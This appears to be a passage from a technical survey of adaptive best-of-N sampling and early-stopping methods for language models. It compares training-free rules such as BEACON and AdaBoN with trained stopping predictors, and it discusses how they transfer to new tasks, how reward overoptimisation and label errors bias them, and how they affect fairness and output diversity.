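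The conversion cancels any constant added to all the rewards for a prompt, but it doesn't correct for differences in scale. If a reward model gives scores between 0.12 and 0.19, as in the earlier ArmoRM example, even the worst answer has an acceptance rate of about 0.97 relative to the best, so the system would accept almost anything. If good and bad answers differ by 20 points, almost every answer below the benchmark would have an acceptance rate near zero. Jacobson and colleagues reuse the tail estimate in their method, but first divide the rewards by a typical spread for the reward model.

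Kalayci and colleagues tested the algorithm on 200 chat prompts with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. For each combination, they generated 960 answers and simulated the search in 100 random orders. At target acceptance rates of 0.75 or higher, the algorithm used 15–35% fewer candidates than fixed best-of-N with the same average acceptance rate, and the reduction grew as the target rose.

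This saving is smaller than BEACON's, but it was measured against a stronger baseline. Kalayci and colleagues chose the matching fixed N separately for each prompt, so the baseline already accounted for differences in difficulty, and the saving comes from stopping once a sample happens to score well.

Another test compared the best rewards from the adaptive rule and from fixed best-of-N with the same average number of candidates. The adaptive rule won more than 54% of the time for most cost settings, counting ties as half a win. Equal methods would each score 50%, so the advantage in any one comparison is slight. These tests measure quality only by the same rewards the algorithm uses.

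### Choosing the size of a second batch

AdaBoN avoids most of the delay of sequential stopping by sampling in two batches. It works on several prompts at once, with a fixed total budget, and uses the first batch to decide how to divide the rest of the budget among them.

Raman and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two right-or-wrong prompts, with success rates of 95% and 5% per candidate, and a total budget of 50 candidates. An equal split gives each prompt 25 candidates and solves 1.72 prompts on average. A two-stage plan first draws 10 candidates for each prompt and, if only one is solved, gives the remaining 30 to the other. This raises the average to 1.87. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the hard prompt, whose chance of failure falls from 28% to 13%.

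Rewards from a preference model are harder to use for stopping, because a score alone does not show whether a prompt is solved. AdaBoN estimates each prompt's reward distribution by placing a small bell curve over every reward in the first batch and averaging the curves. It then simulates further draws from this estimate to find the expected best reward after any number of additional candidates, and uses these results to divide the remaining candidates among the prompts.

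This last step uses the same greedy procedure as Damani and colleagues, but it predicts gains from rewards for the current prompts instead of using a trained network. The procedure is optimal if the estimated distributions are correct. With a small first batch, the estimate above the highest observed reward depends heavily on the width chosen for the bell curves.

In tests on 50 batches of prompts with 12 combinations of language model and reward model, AdaBoN outperformed an equal split of the same budget, winning up to 70% of the time on some batches. It remained competitive with equal splits that had 20% more candidates. For most combinations, it did better as the number of prompts in the batch grew, because there were more opportunities to move candidates from one prompt to another.

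Raman and colleagues designed the method for small groups of prompts and large budgets, such as when a small model runs on a personal device. They say that Damani and colleagues' predictor brings no significant improvement at large budgets. This claim fits the online allocation results on code but not on maths, where savings were marginal at small budgets.

AdaBoN has no advantage when there is only one prompt. Jacobson and colleagues point out that the second batch must then use all the remaining budget, whatever the first batch contains. If the budget is 100 and the first batch has 20 candidates, the second always has 80. The system generates as many candidates as best-of-100 but has to wait for two batches instead of one. An online service that handles each request separately would therefore do better with ordinary best-of-N.

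AdaBoN has this limitation because it is designed to divide a fixed budget, so it doesn't stop early when the candidates so far are good enough. Jacobson and colleagues' two-batch method can skip the second batch if it isn't worth the extra compute.

### Learning from other prompts' rewards

Oostermeijer and Jones (2026) present a stopping method in *LAND*, a paper in the proceedings of the Eleventh Conference on Machine Translation. According to Jacobson and colleagues, the method fits a mixture of reward distributions to a set of calibration prompts. For a new prompt, it stops when the expected improvement from another answer falls below a threshold, which the operator sets to achieve a target average number of answers.

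Data from calibration prompts can justify stopping earlier. Suppose the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 on half of the calibration prompts and 1 on the other half. If rewards are normally distributed and the first two for a new prompt differ by only 0.05, the prompt has a 90% probability of belonging to the low-variance group. A system with this information could reasonably stop after two candidates. BEACON needs at least three because its default prior doesn't contain this information. Wan and colleagues note that more informative priors reduce this minimum, in some cases to zero.

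LAND is therefore hard to classify as a method with or without a trained stopping model. It does not train a network to read prompts or judge answers, and it learns about each new prompt from that prompt's rewards. But it depends on data collected in advance, and its calibration could be wrong if the new prompts have a different mix of reward distributions. The regression that Jacobson and colleagues fit to rewards from other prompts raises the same difficulty.

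### What training-free rules still need

BEACON, Kalayci and colleagues' rule and AdaBoN need no auxiliary stopping model, but they depend on a trained reward model. In BEACON's main experiments, the reward model, Nemotron, had 70 billion parameters, while the Llama generator had 3 billion and the Qwen generator 7 billion. Manvi and colleagues' fine-tuned generator needs no separate reward model at inference. An operator who already uses a reward model for best-of-N can add BEACON without further training, but one who doesn't must first find or train a reward model suited to the task.

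Both stopping rules also require a cost or target. If one candidate costs one cent, BEACON's default cost of 0.1 means the operator would pay one cent to raise the reward by 0.1. Wan and colleagues suggest this value for rewards ranging from about −3 to 3. On Skywork's scale, where the correct and faulty answers to the apple problem differ by about 23 points, a gain of 0.1 is negligible, so the same cost would rarely stop the search.

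In one of Wan and colleagues' calibrations, raising BEACON's cost parameter from 0.05 to 0.2 reduced the average number of candidates from 18.6 to 8.2 and accuracy from 53.4% to 51.8%. To choose a value, they recommend running best-of-32 on 50 to 100 prompts and then trying BEACON at several values. The best-of-32 runs require 1,600 to 3,200 scored answers, far fewer than the 1.9 million that Damani and colleagues generated to train their maths predictor. The operator still has to collect data for the task and tune the rule to it.

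The initial samples limit how much sampling a training-free rule can save. BEACON always draws at least three candidates, so it can draw at most 91% fewer candidates than best-of-32 and 25% fewer than best-of-4. With Grok-3-mini on AlpacaEval, it draws an average of 4.0 candidates, which is close to this minimum. Manvi and colleagues' trained rule can stop after one candidate.

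## Whether trained stopping rules carry over to new tasks and models

Training-free stopping rules estimate the reward distribution anew for each prompt, while trained rules rely on labels collected earlier with a particular set of prompts, generator, reward model and sampling settings. Changing any of these could make a trained rule's predictions wrong, but most of the published evidence is about new prompts.

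### What each change breaks

A trained stopping rule still runs on new kinds of prompts, but its predictions may be inaccurate. For example, the network that Damani and colleagues trained on coding problems would produce a success probability for a legal question, and a user could not tell from the number alone that it was unreliable.

Changing the generator causes more problems. The stopping network takes the generator's hidden state as input, and the operator has to train a new network because another model's hidden state encodes information differently. The stopping model of Manvi and colleagues is a fine-tuned copy of the generator. An operator could keep the fine-tuned Llama to judge a new generator's answers, but it would still predict whether Llama could do better. Suppose Llama solves a problem 1% of the time and the new generator solves it half the time. After a wrong answer, an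 accurate judge trained on Llama would give a win-or-tie probability of 0.99. With a threshold of 0.98, the system would stop even though the new generator's next attempt would have a 50% chance of success.

With a new reward model, the operator can rescore the stored answers and retrain without generating new ones. Neither step is needed for success rates on maths and code, which come from checking answers. For the win-or-tie model, the operator also has to choose a new tie margin. Manvi and colleagues' margin of 0.01 would produce almost no ties on Skywork's much wider scale. The share of "No" labels would fall from about 70% to 50%, and the model would no longer learn to recognise prompts where another attempt is pointless.

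Success rates change with the sampling settings. Damani and colleagues drew all their training answers for best-of-N at a temperature of 0.7, so their labels may be wrong for a system that samples at 1.0. But adding the temperature schedule hardly affected the win-or-tie model's accuracy on GSM8K at thresholds of 0.96 and above.

Longer reasoning is a bigger change, and retraining may not fully compensate for it. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort, its success rate became harder to predict from the prompt. They also found that hidden states linearly predicted human difficulty ratings better than the model's own success rate. Human ratings stay valid when the generator or its settings change, but they don't measure what a particular model can do.

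### The case for retraining

Like Raman and colleagues, Jacobson and colleagues claim that Damani and colleagues' predictor needs retraining for each new domain, language model, decoding strategy or budget. They make this claim in a survey of related work and do not test it.

Changing the budget does not always require retraining, either for chat or for right-or-wrong tasks. The chat predictor estimates the gain from each candidate up to the eighth, and the allocator takes the total budget as a separate input, so the operator would need new training data only to give some prompt more than eight candidates. In the offline version, the operator only has to solve the allocation problem again for the new budget.

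In their code experiments, Damani and colleagues avoided testing whether a new domain requires retraining. The official test set of TACO, a collection of programming problems, has a very different mix of difficulties from the official training set, so they took their training, validation and test problems all from the training set. They explain that their method aims at accurate allocation within one distribution, and they leave predictors that can handle a change of distribution to future work.

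This choice may have made the test easier in another way. TACO's creators had fine-tuned the StarCoder generator on their dataset. If they used the official training set, the generator had already been trained on the problems in Damani and colleagues' test. Its hidden state might then partly reflect whether it had memorized a solution, which would not help predict success on a new problem.

Offline allocation can far exceed its budget when the mix of prompts changes, a risk that Damani and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the developer sorts prompts into three bins of equal size and assigns them 2, 6 and 16 candidates per prompt, for an average of 8. If 60% of the prompts in use fall into the last bin and 20% into each of the others, the average rises to 11.2, or 40% over budget, even if every prediction is correct.

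### From chat prompts to school maths

The best evidence that a trained stopping model can handle new prompts comes from Manvi and colleagues, who trained their model on real chat prompts and tested it on AlpacaEval (general instructions) and GSM8K. The table shows how well different methods picked the best of 16 answers.

| Method of choosing | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
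| Random answer | 21.2% | 84.2% |
| Llama without fine-tuning | 24.4% | 86.7% |
| Bradley-Terry reward model, same training pairs | 33.2% | 87.7% |
| Win-or-tie probability | 33.8% | 91.0% |
| ArmoRM, which labelled the pairs | 36.3% | 92.6% |

On AlpacaEval, the two models trained on the chat data performed about equally well. The win-or-tie model achieved 83% of ArmoRM's improvement over a random answer, and the Bradley-Terry model achieved 79%. On GSM8K, the win-or-tie model achieved 81%, but the Bradley-Terry model achieved only 42%.

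The two models had the same base model and training pairs, so the difference in transfer must come from the training method. One model predicts a word, while the other has a new output layer. It would therefore be too general to say that trained models transfer badly.

The GSM8K experiment tests new prompts with the same generator. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the training answers, learned to judge them, and then wrote and judged the GSM8K answers, so what it had learned about its own abilities was still relevant.

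The table also measures how well each method chooses an answer, not when it stops. The separate test on GSM8K showed that stopping worked on maths too. But Manvi and colleagues did not train a version on maths problems, and such a version might have done better. They also reported GSM8K results for a range of thresholds. An operator who chose a threshold using chat prompts would not know in advance how many candidates that threshold would use on maths.

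### The extreme-variance chat test

Damani and colleagues also tested their chat predictor on a subset of the 5,000 test prompts. They generated several answers to each prompt, measured how much the rewards varied, and kept only the 10% of prompts with the least variation and the 10% with the most. On this subset, the predictor saved 25–40% of the compute, compared with 0–10% on the full test set.

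The subset was meant to represent the greater variety of prompts that a public chatbot might receive. It changes the mix of prompts but not the domain, since all the prompts came from the same chat collection as the training data. The generator and reward model also stayed the same. Selecting the extremes makes prediction easier because it removes the prompts in the middle, which are hardest to classify.

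A simple case shows why the savings rise. Suppose that half the prompts always give equally good answers, and the other half benefit from more candidates. A fixed plan with B candidates per prompt wastes B − 1 candidates on every prompt in the first half. A predictor that can tell the halves apart generates only one candidate for each of those prompts, and gets the same reward with an average of (B + 1)/2 candidates. This saves 25% when B is 2 and 40% when B is 5. The larger savings on the extreme prompts therefore show that adaptive allocation helps when prompts differ greatly, as Bae found for routing problems, but not that the predictor would work on maths or legal questions.

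### Difficulty probes in new domains

Several recent experiments test related predictors, often called probes, outside the domain where they were trained. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) tests probes that predict whether a model's answer is false. Probes trained on trivia questions from TriviaQA were 5–16 percentage points less accurate on two other benchmarks than probes trained on those benchmarks, but they still beat baselines based on the model's output probabilities by 20–30 points.

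*DiffAdapt* is closer to budget allocation, since its difficulty probe sets a reasoning style and token limit. It trained the probe and chose its thresholds on maths problems alone, then applied both unchanged to MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy was 2.0 to 7.4 points higher than with a fixed strategy, across two models and five token budgets. Some of this improvement may come from the reasoning styles themselves. Assigning the same styles to prompts at random would show how much the difficulty predictions contributed.

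Two other papers also report encouraging results on transfer. In *The LLM Already Knows* (2025), a difficulty estimator based on hidden states performed well in an unseen domain compared with a baseline trained on that domain. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) notes that probes for language tasks often perform poorly when the domain or task changes. Its probes for code, however, transferred well enough between two benchmarks to suggest that they detect signs of correctness shared by both.

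None of these experiments involves allocating candidates for best-of-N sampling, which can be more sensitive to prediction errors. A probe may rank new prompts correctly but overestimate the probability for each one. On Damani and colleagues' coding problems, predicting a 1% chance of success instead of zero was enough to waste much of a large budget.

Process reward models also transfer poorly to unfamiliar generators. In *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026), an uncalibrated scorer gave questions budgets within a narrow range, and accuracy stayed flat as the target changed. Calibrating the scorer to predict a distribution of future success instead of a single score restored control over the trade-off between accuracy and compute. Park and colleagues solved the same problem by fine-tuning their scorer on solutions from the generator in use. This avoids training a scorer from scratch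 but still requires new labelled data for each generator.

### What training-free rules have to relearn

Training-free rules work well with a new generator or temperature because they use rewards from the current system. They are more sensitive to a change of reward model. If the new reward model's scores are ten times as spread out, BEACON's cost of 0.1 has the same effect as a cost of 0.01 on the old scale. In a calibration by Wan and colleagues, reducing the cost from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the average number of candidates from 12.8 to 28.4, but raised accuracy only from 52.9% to 54.2%.

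Wan and colleagues also recommend different cost settings for different tasks, from 0.05 for hard reasoning with a small model to 0.4 for interactive chat. An operator who moves BEACON to a new task may therefore have to tune the cost again.

The main experiments give more support for transfer. With the cost fixed at 0.1, BEACON used far fewer candidates than best-of-32 in every case across three generators, two kinds of task and two reward models. Switching from Nemotron to Skywork changed the average number of candidates by at most 0.5. Such close agreement suggests that the two sets of rewards had a similar spread, either naturally or after rescaling, so the comparison does not test transfer to a reward model with a very different scale.

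Kalayci and colleagues also tested one training-free rule with several generators and two reward models. They compared its value, after subtracting a penalty for generation, with that of the best fixed N for each generator. The adaptive rule usually did better, without being tuned to the generator. But both datasets consist of chat prompts, so the results give little evidence about maths or code.

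Wan and colleagues report no experiments with BEACON's version for right-or-wrong rewards. When they used BEACON to produce training data for maths problems with checkable answers, they kept the normal version and adjusted the reward model's scores instead. For correct answers, they doubled positive scores and halved negative ones, and for wrong answers they did the opposite. This widens the gap between right and wrong answers, which could make the rewards less like a normal distribution. It also requires knowing the solution, so it could not be used to answer new questions.

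Jacobson and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each combination of generator, reward model and dataset, using half the prompts to make predictions for the other half. They did not test whether a regression fitted on one combination works on another. Their percentiles do not depend on the reward scale, but their formula for the expected improvement assumes continuous rewards, and they leave reward models that measure correctness to future work.

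### The missing head-to-head comparison

Wan and colleagues chose BEACON's baselines because they were widely used, and didn't include Damani and colleagues' predictor or Manvi and colleagues' stopping model. Their results therefore can't show whether BEACON transfers better than a trained rule.

The BEACON paper's closest comparison with a trained stopping rule is with RASC, an earlier method by the same lead author that scores the quality of the reasoning in each answer. The paper describes RASC as a heuristic in the main experiment but lists it among fine-tuned verifiers in the survey of related work. With Qwen on maths, RASC reached 49.5% with an average of 4.3 candidates, and BEACON reached 54.0% with 6.5. The difference cannot be attributed to the stopping rule, because BEACON drew more candidates and used a large reward model to choose among them.

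Manvi and colleagues compared a trained rule with a training-free one on new prompts, but the training-free rule was only a threshold on ArmoRM's raw score. Unlike BEACON and the rule from Kalayci and colleagues, this threshold does not adapt to the rewards for each prompt.

A decisive experiment would use one generator, one reward model and large pools of scored answers to chat, maths and coding prompts. Researchers would train the win-or-tie model and the budget predictor on the chat prompts alone, and use the same prompts to set the cost parameters for BEACON and for the rule by Kalayci and colleagues. They would then test all four methods on maths and code. The reward model would label the training data, supply the rewards for the training-free rules and choose the final answer for every method.

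They would also train a second version of each trained rule on maths and a third on code, and retune the training-free rules for each task. The difference in performance between the chat version and the version made for the task would measure how much each rule loses in transfer. Without this comparison, they could not tell whether a rule that did badly on code had transferred poorly or was a poor rule for code anyway.

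The comparison should use the same average number of candidates for every rule. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* is a good example to follow because it varies each rule's setting and applies every rule to the stored answers in the same random orders. The researchers should also report results at the settings chosen on chat. A rule might perform well at four candidates per prompt but draw twelve on code when left at its chat setting, and matching the averages would hide this.

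The test would need several thousand prompts. Suppose exactly one of the two rules gives a correct answer on 4% of problems. With 120 problems, as in BEACON's maths test, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.8 percentage points. With 4,000 problems it is about 0.3 points, which is small enough to detect a one-point difference.

Some of the data for this test already exist in Jacobson and colleagues' simulations, which use 960 rewards for each of 200 chat prompts, with the same Llama model and reward model as Manvi and colleagues' experiment. Researchers would also need the text of those answers to run the win-or-tie model, and would have to build similar pools for maths and code. Repeating the test with a second generator, as *The LLM Already Knows* does for its difficulty estimator, would show how well a trained rule carries over to a new model.

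## How errors in rewards and labels bias the decision to stop

Wan and colleagues warn that trained stopping models may introduce bias, but they do not say what kind. They could mean a reward model's systematic errors, such as overrating neatly formatted answers, errors that a stopping model learns from its training labels, or worse performance on some kinds of prompts than on others.

Of these problems, only label errors are specific to trained stopping. Reward errors affect every method that uses rewards to stop or to choose an answer, including BEACON. Unequal service can arise whenever the number of candidates varies between prompts.

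A trained stopping model can also pick up reward errors through its labels. ArmoRM labelled the training pairs for Manvi and colleagues' win-or-tie model, so if ArmoRM scores long answers too highly, the model will overestimate how hard they are to beat. Replacing ArmoRM later would not correct this unless the win-or-tie model were retrained. With BEACON, by contrast, a better reward model improves the stopping decisions immediately.

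### Why a selected score overstates quality

Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent standard normal variables. An answer with a score of 2 has an expected quality of only 1, because quality and error have the same distribution and so each contributes half of the score on average.

Best-of-N sampling picks the answer with the highest score, so it favors answers whose scores are too high. If true quality and scoring error are independent standard normal variables, the best score among four candidates averages 1.46, while the true quality of that answer averages 0.73. With 32 candidates, the averages are 2.93 and 1.46. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

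A stopping rule that uses the scores without correction will draw too many candidates. If another candidate would raise the best score by 0.1 on average, it would raise true quality by only 0.05, so in this simple case the operator can correct the error by doubling the cost parameter.

In the example, true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls, so the example explains overstated quality but not why more sampling can make answers worse. True quality can fall only if the reward model is less reliable at the top of its range than elsewhere.

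### How false acceptances accumulate

On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the danger is that the verifier accepts a wrong answer. Suppose the generator cannot solve a problem and the verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers. The chance that it accepts at least one of 32 answers is 1 − 0.98^32, or 48%. To keep that chance at 2%, the verifier could accept only about one wrong answer in 1,600.

The same verifier is much safer on easy problems. If half of the answers are correct and the verifier accepts all the correct ones, 2% of the first accepted answers will be wrong. If 5% of the answers are correct, that share rises to 28%. These figures assume that the verifier's mistakes are independent. If the generator keeps repeating a wrong answer, the verifier may accept it every time or never, so further draws add less risk.

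Rho and Lee show why extra candidates are risky on hard prompts. If the number of acceptable answers is fixed, adding an unacceptable one can never prevent a false acceptance, because it either leaves the top-scoring answer unchanged or replaces it. The risk therefore grows until the generator has had enough attempts to produce acceptable answers that can outscore the unacceptable ones.

In Rho and Lee's film-review experiment, false acceptances rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32. Mean true reward also rose, so an operator tracking only the average would have missed the problem. Rho and Lee present the rise in false acceptances as evidence about hard prompts, although the counts cover the whole test set. They address the problem with the outside-option reward model and rising threshold described earlier.

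### Reward overoptimisation in best-of-N

In an early study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated one reward model as the true measure of quality and trained others on its preferences. They showed that selecting too hard on the trained models' scores could lower true quality. Later experiments on tasks with known answers have also found that true quality rises and then falls as selection gets stronger.

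In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per problem from Llama 3.2 3B and chose among them with OASST, a small open reward model. They also tested a penalty for unusual answers. To detect these, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers, so that a large prediction error would indicate an unusual one. The table shows accuracy at N = 512, with the best accuracy at any N in brackets.

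| Benchmark | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) | 80.3% (81.3%) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% (11.5%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% (17.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, selecting answers by reward cut accuracy by nine tenths from its best level. Picking the most typical answer without using the reward worked better on both MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, so OASST's scores made selection worse on these benchmarks. The penalty network was trained only on answers to GSM8K training problems. This auxiliary model reduces bias, whereas Wan and colleagues worry that trained stopping models will increase it.

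The absolute accuracies that Yu and colleagues report on MATH-500 may be too low. Park and colleagues measured 22.6% for a single answer from the smaller Llama 3.2 1B on the same benchmark, so Yu and colleagues may have used an unsuitable prompt or marked correct answers wrong.

Better reward models can avoid most of the decline. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) used reward models to choose among 8,192 answers that Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, gave to each GSM8K problem (this team is separate from the two Huang-led groups discussed earlier). With OASST, accuracy was 5.6% lower than for a single answer. With three larger reward models, it was 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1% higher, the last with ArmoRM.

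Their theory explains why the safe number of candidates depends on the reward model. With rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants, best-of-N falls short of a better method of generating answers by at most

C log(1/ε)/N + ε√N,

provided that N is large enough. C is larger when the language model rarely produces the better method's answers, and ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers. The first term falls with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second rises because best-of-N can make a rare answer up to N times as likely to win. If one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets the highest possible reward, the system returns such an answer 3% of the time with 32 candidates and 63% of the time with 1,000.

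Balancing the two terms gives a best N that grows roughly as ε^(−2/3), so the best N is about 4.6 times as large for a reward model with a tenth of the error. But the operator knows neither C nor ε for a new prompt. Huang and colleagues say it may be impossible to know where overoptimisation begins, especially for individual prompts.

The paper proposes a method that accepts each candidate with a probability that increases with its reward, instead of always returning the candidate with the highest reward. With OASST, this turned the 5.6% loss into a gain of 0.9%. With ArmoRM, the gain was 12.4%, about the same as for best-of-N, which suggests that there was little overoptimisation to correct.

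Khalaf and colleagues instead look for what they call the hacking threshold, the value of N at which mean true quality peaks. Their method needs both reward scores and true quality scores for a sample of answers. The true scores could come from a stronger judge that is too expensive for everyday use. The method gives one setting for all prompts, so it may not be safe for every individual prompt.

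In their abstract, they call the rise and fall inevitable, but their theorem also allows quality to keep rising. The theorem is also too broad, because it limits mean quality to at most one turning point for any relationship between reward and true quality. Suppose quality is 1 below the 50th reward percentile, 0 from there to the 99th, 1 from the 99th to the 99.99th and 0 above that. Mean quality then falls from 0.51 for a single answer to 0.10 at N = 10, rises to 0.94 at N = 500 and later falls towards zero. The claim holds if quality rises with reward up to some point and falls beyond it. That is a reasonable assumption for many reward models, but an operator who finds one peak should still test larger values of N before treating it as the best.

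### When a high threshold makes things worse

Stopping early reduces overoptimisation compared with drawing the full budget. A system that stops before its limit of 32 candidates has drawn only some of the answers that best-of-32 would have drawn. If it returns a bad answer with a top reward, best-of-32 would also have drawn that answer and would have returned either it or another top-reward answer.

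Adaptive stopping can do better or worse than a fixed N that uses the same amount of computation. Suppose true quality equals the reward percentile for 95% of answers, but the 5% with the highest rewards exploit flaws in the reward model and have a true quality of zero. A stopping rule draws answers until one reaches a given reward percentile, with no limit on the number of draws. The table compares this rule with a fixed N equal to the average number of answers it draws.

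| Threshold | Mean candidates | Worthless answers returned: stopping | Worthless answers returned: fixed N | Mean quality: stopping | Mean quality: fixed N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 | 20.0% | 18.5% | 0.680 | 0.619 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 25.0% | 22.6% | 0.656 | 0.613 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 50.0% | 40.1% | 0.463 | 0.517 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 100.0% | 64.2% | 0.000 | 0.324 |

At a threshold of 0.75 or 0.80, the stopping rule returns slightly more worthless answers than fixed sampling, but its mean quality is higher because it never returns a mediocre one. At 0.90 the advantage disappears. At 0.95 the rule rejects every good answer and keeps sampling until one exploits the reward model. A limit of 32 candidates would reduce the share of worthless answers from 100% to 81%, the same share as best-of-32.

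Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar test with 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt. They made the reward agree with true quality except among the top-scoring answers, where higher rewards meant lower quality. Even when only the top 5% were affected, best-of-N did worse with about 50 or more candidates. A method that chose partly at random, with its randomness tuned on the true scores, achieved about 10% more true reward.

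The danger of overoptimisation depends on how many candidates can be drawn before the reward model becomes unreliable, and the adaptive systems in published tests usually draw far fewer than 50. BEACON's results with Nemotron suggest little overoptimisation by 32 candidates, since stopping earlier slightly lowered accuracy.

### What BEACON does with unreliable rewards

BEACON draws more candidates when a prompt's rewards vary more, but it cannot distinguish variation in quality from variation in the reward model's errors.

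Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 on two prompts, while the reward error has a standard deviation of 0.5 on one and 2 on the other. The rewards then have standard deviations of 1.12 and 2.24. After the same number of candidates, the expected gain from another draw appears twice as large on the noisier prompt, but the expected gain in true quality is half as large. BEACON will therefore tend to draw more samples on the prompt where they improve true quality less.

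A single overrated answer can also cause BEACON to keep sampling. If the first three rewards are 0.1, 0.3 and 5.0, the expected gain from one more candidate is 1.17, far above the default cost of 0.1, so BEACON samples again. If the third answer is bad, BEACON uses more computation and still returns that answer unless a later reward exceeds 5.0. Its outlier filter does not prevent this because it removes only unusually low rewards, a choice Wan and colleagues made to preserve information about the best answers.

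BEACON's guarantee assumes accurate rewards, and Wan and colleagues list as a limitation that a systematically miscalibrated reward model could lead to poor stopping decisions. For future work, they suggest estimating uncertainty from the disagreement among an ensemble of reward models and including it when BEACON updates its estimates.

How much an ensemble would help depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, a score of 2 from one reward model implied an expected quality of 1. If four models average 2 and their errors are independent, the expected quality is 1.6. If half of the error variance is shared by all four, it is only 1.23. Models trained on the same preferences may all score certain formats too highly, and their close agreement would then make an overrated answer look reliably good.

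Khalaf and colleagues list ensembles among several remedies for overoptimisation that have had varying success. Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for scoring. Nemotron is already far larger than the Llama and Qwen generators in BEACON's experiments, so adding three more scorers of its size could use more compute than early stopping saves.

### Correct answers labelled wrong

Damani and colleagues give the clearest example of label errors harming a stopping method. To train their maths predictor, they first used an automatic checker that extracted each final answer from a LaTeX box and compared it with the known solution. The checker rejected many correct answers, some because they were not in a box and others because they were written differently, such as 25/2 instead of 12.5, "x=2" instead of 2, or 11.00 instead of 11.

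These errors trained the predictor to rate some easy problems as hard, so the allocator gave those problems very few candidates. Formatting errors do not average out over the 128 answers per problem, as random labelling errors partly would, because a checker that rejects a correct fraction once will probably reject it every time.

The budget also affects whether a label that is too low leads to too few candidates or too many. Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time, but the checker rejects 95% of its correct answers. The label is then 0.04 instead of 0.8. With a tight budget that allows another candidate only if the predicted gain is at least 0.05, the problem gets no candidates when it should get two. With a larger budget that lowers the cutoff to 0.01, it gets 34 when it should get three.

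To correct the labels, Damani and colleagues added a second stage, in which they used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to check whether each answer rejected by the automatic checker was numerically equivalent to the known solution. If a response had no boxed answer, they gave Llama the whole response. They did not recheck accepted answers, since the automatic checker did not accept wrong ones. They say that the second stage significantly improved the evaluation and made training more stable, but they do not report error rates before and after adding it.

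In the second stage, Llama made the opposite error and accepted a small number of wrong answers. The prompt's instruction to treat 7% and 7 as equivalent may have contributed. That instruction is sensible if the question asks for a percentage but wrong if it asks for a number.

Even rare false acceptances matter when there are 128 answers to check. If Llama accepted 1% of wrong answers, an unsolvable problem would have a 72% chance of at least one "correct" answer, and its average label would be 0.01 instead of zero. Predictions of about that size caused much of a large budget to go to unsolvable coding problems. The same two-stage checker also measured success in the maths experiments, so false acceptances could have inflated the reported success rates of both fixed best-of-N and adaptive allocation, particularly at large budgets.

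### Which prompts get fewer candidates

Damani and colleagues' allocator can treat prompts unequally even when its predictions and labels are perfect, because it maximises the average success rate. For maths and code, it may draw no candidates for a prompt and return a default reply such as "I don't know". For chat, it must draw at least one candidate per prompt.

If the model could never have solved the problem, the user loses nothing by getting a default reply. A default reply is also more honest than a wrong answer, although both count as failures in the success rate. But if the problem is hard and solvable, the user loses a real chance of an answer. The table shows the chance of success for each of the three prompts used earlier to explain the allocator, which have single-answer success rates of 50%, 20% and 5%.

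| Mean budget per prompt | Method | 50% prompt | 20% prompt | 5% prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allocator | 75.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| 1 | Equal split | 50.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | Allocator | 93.8% | 79.0% | 5.0% | 59.3% |
| 4 | Equal split | 93.8% | 59.0% | 18.5% | 57.1% |
| 10 | Allocator | 96.9% | 89.3% | 53.7% | 79.9% |
| 10 | Equal split | 99.9% | 89.3% | 40.1% | 76.4% |

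With an average budget of four candidates per prompt, the allocator raises the average success rate by about two percentage points, but the hardest prompt's chance of success falls from 18.5% to 5%. With a budget of ten, the hardest prompt benefits most, and the easiest prompt's success rate falls by three points. If heavy traffic reduced the budget per prompt, users with hard problems would lose their candidates first.

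If prompt difficulty is related to who is asking, the allocator can disadvantage a whole group of users. A model that is weaker in one language would succeed less often on prompts in that language, so at a small budget the system would draw fewer candidates for those prompts and widen the gap in success rates between languages.

Training-free rules such as BEACON can also stop sampling early on hard prompts, but only after drawing a few candidates, so the user can still get a good answer if one is among them. When a predictor assigns zero candidates to a prompt, the system has no samples to show whether the prediction was wrong.

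Generating at least one candidate for every prompt would limit this harm but lower average success somewhat. Operators could also measure success separately for easy and hard prompts, and for different languages. Damani and colleagues report how their allocator divided computation among difficulty groups, but not how much each group's success rate changed compared with an equal split.

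## What early stopping does to the diversity of outputs

Wan and colleagues warn that trained stopping models may reduce output diversity, but they don't define diversity. It could mean variety among the candidates for a single prompt, which gives the reward model more to choose from. It could also mean variety in the answers returned when people repeat a prompt, such as whether a hundred users who ask for a bakery name get different names or nearly all get the same one. Or it could mean variety in the answers collected for further training, which matters because a model may learn to write in only one way if its examples are all alike.

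Compared with a large fixed N, early stopping tends to reduce variety among the candidates but increase it among the returned answers. Suppose the prompt asks for a bakery name. A system that stops after two samples has fewer names to choose from than one that draws 32. But the system that draws 32 always returns the name the reward model scores highest, so the same few names will keep coming up when the prompt is repeated. A system that draws one name and returns it gives answers as varied as the language model's own samples.

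### BEACON's diversity labels

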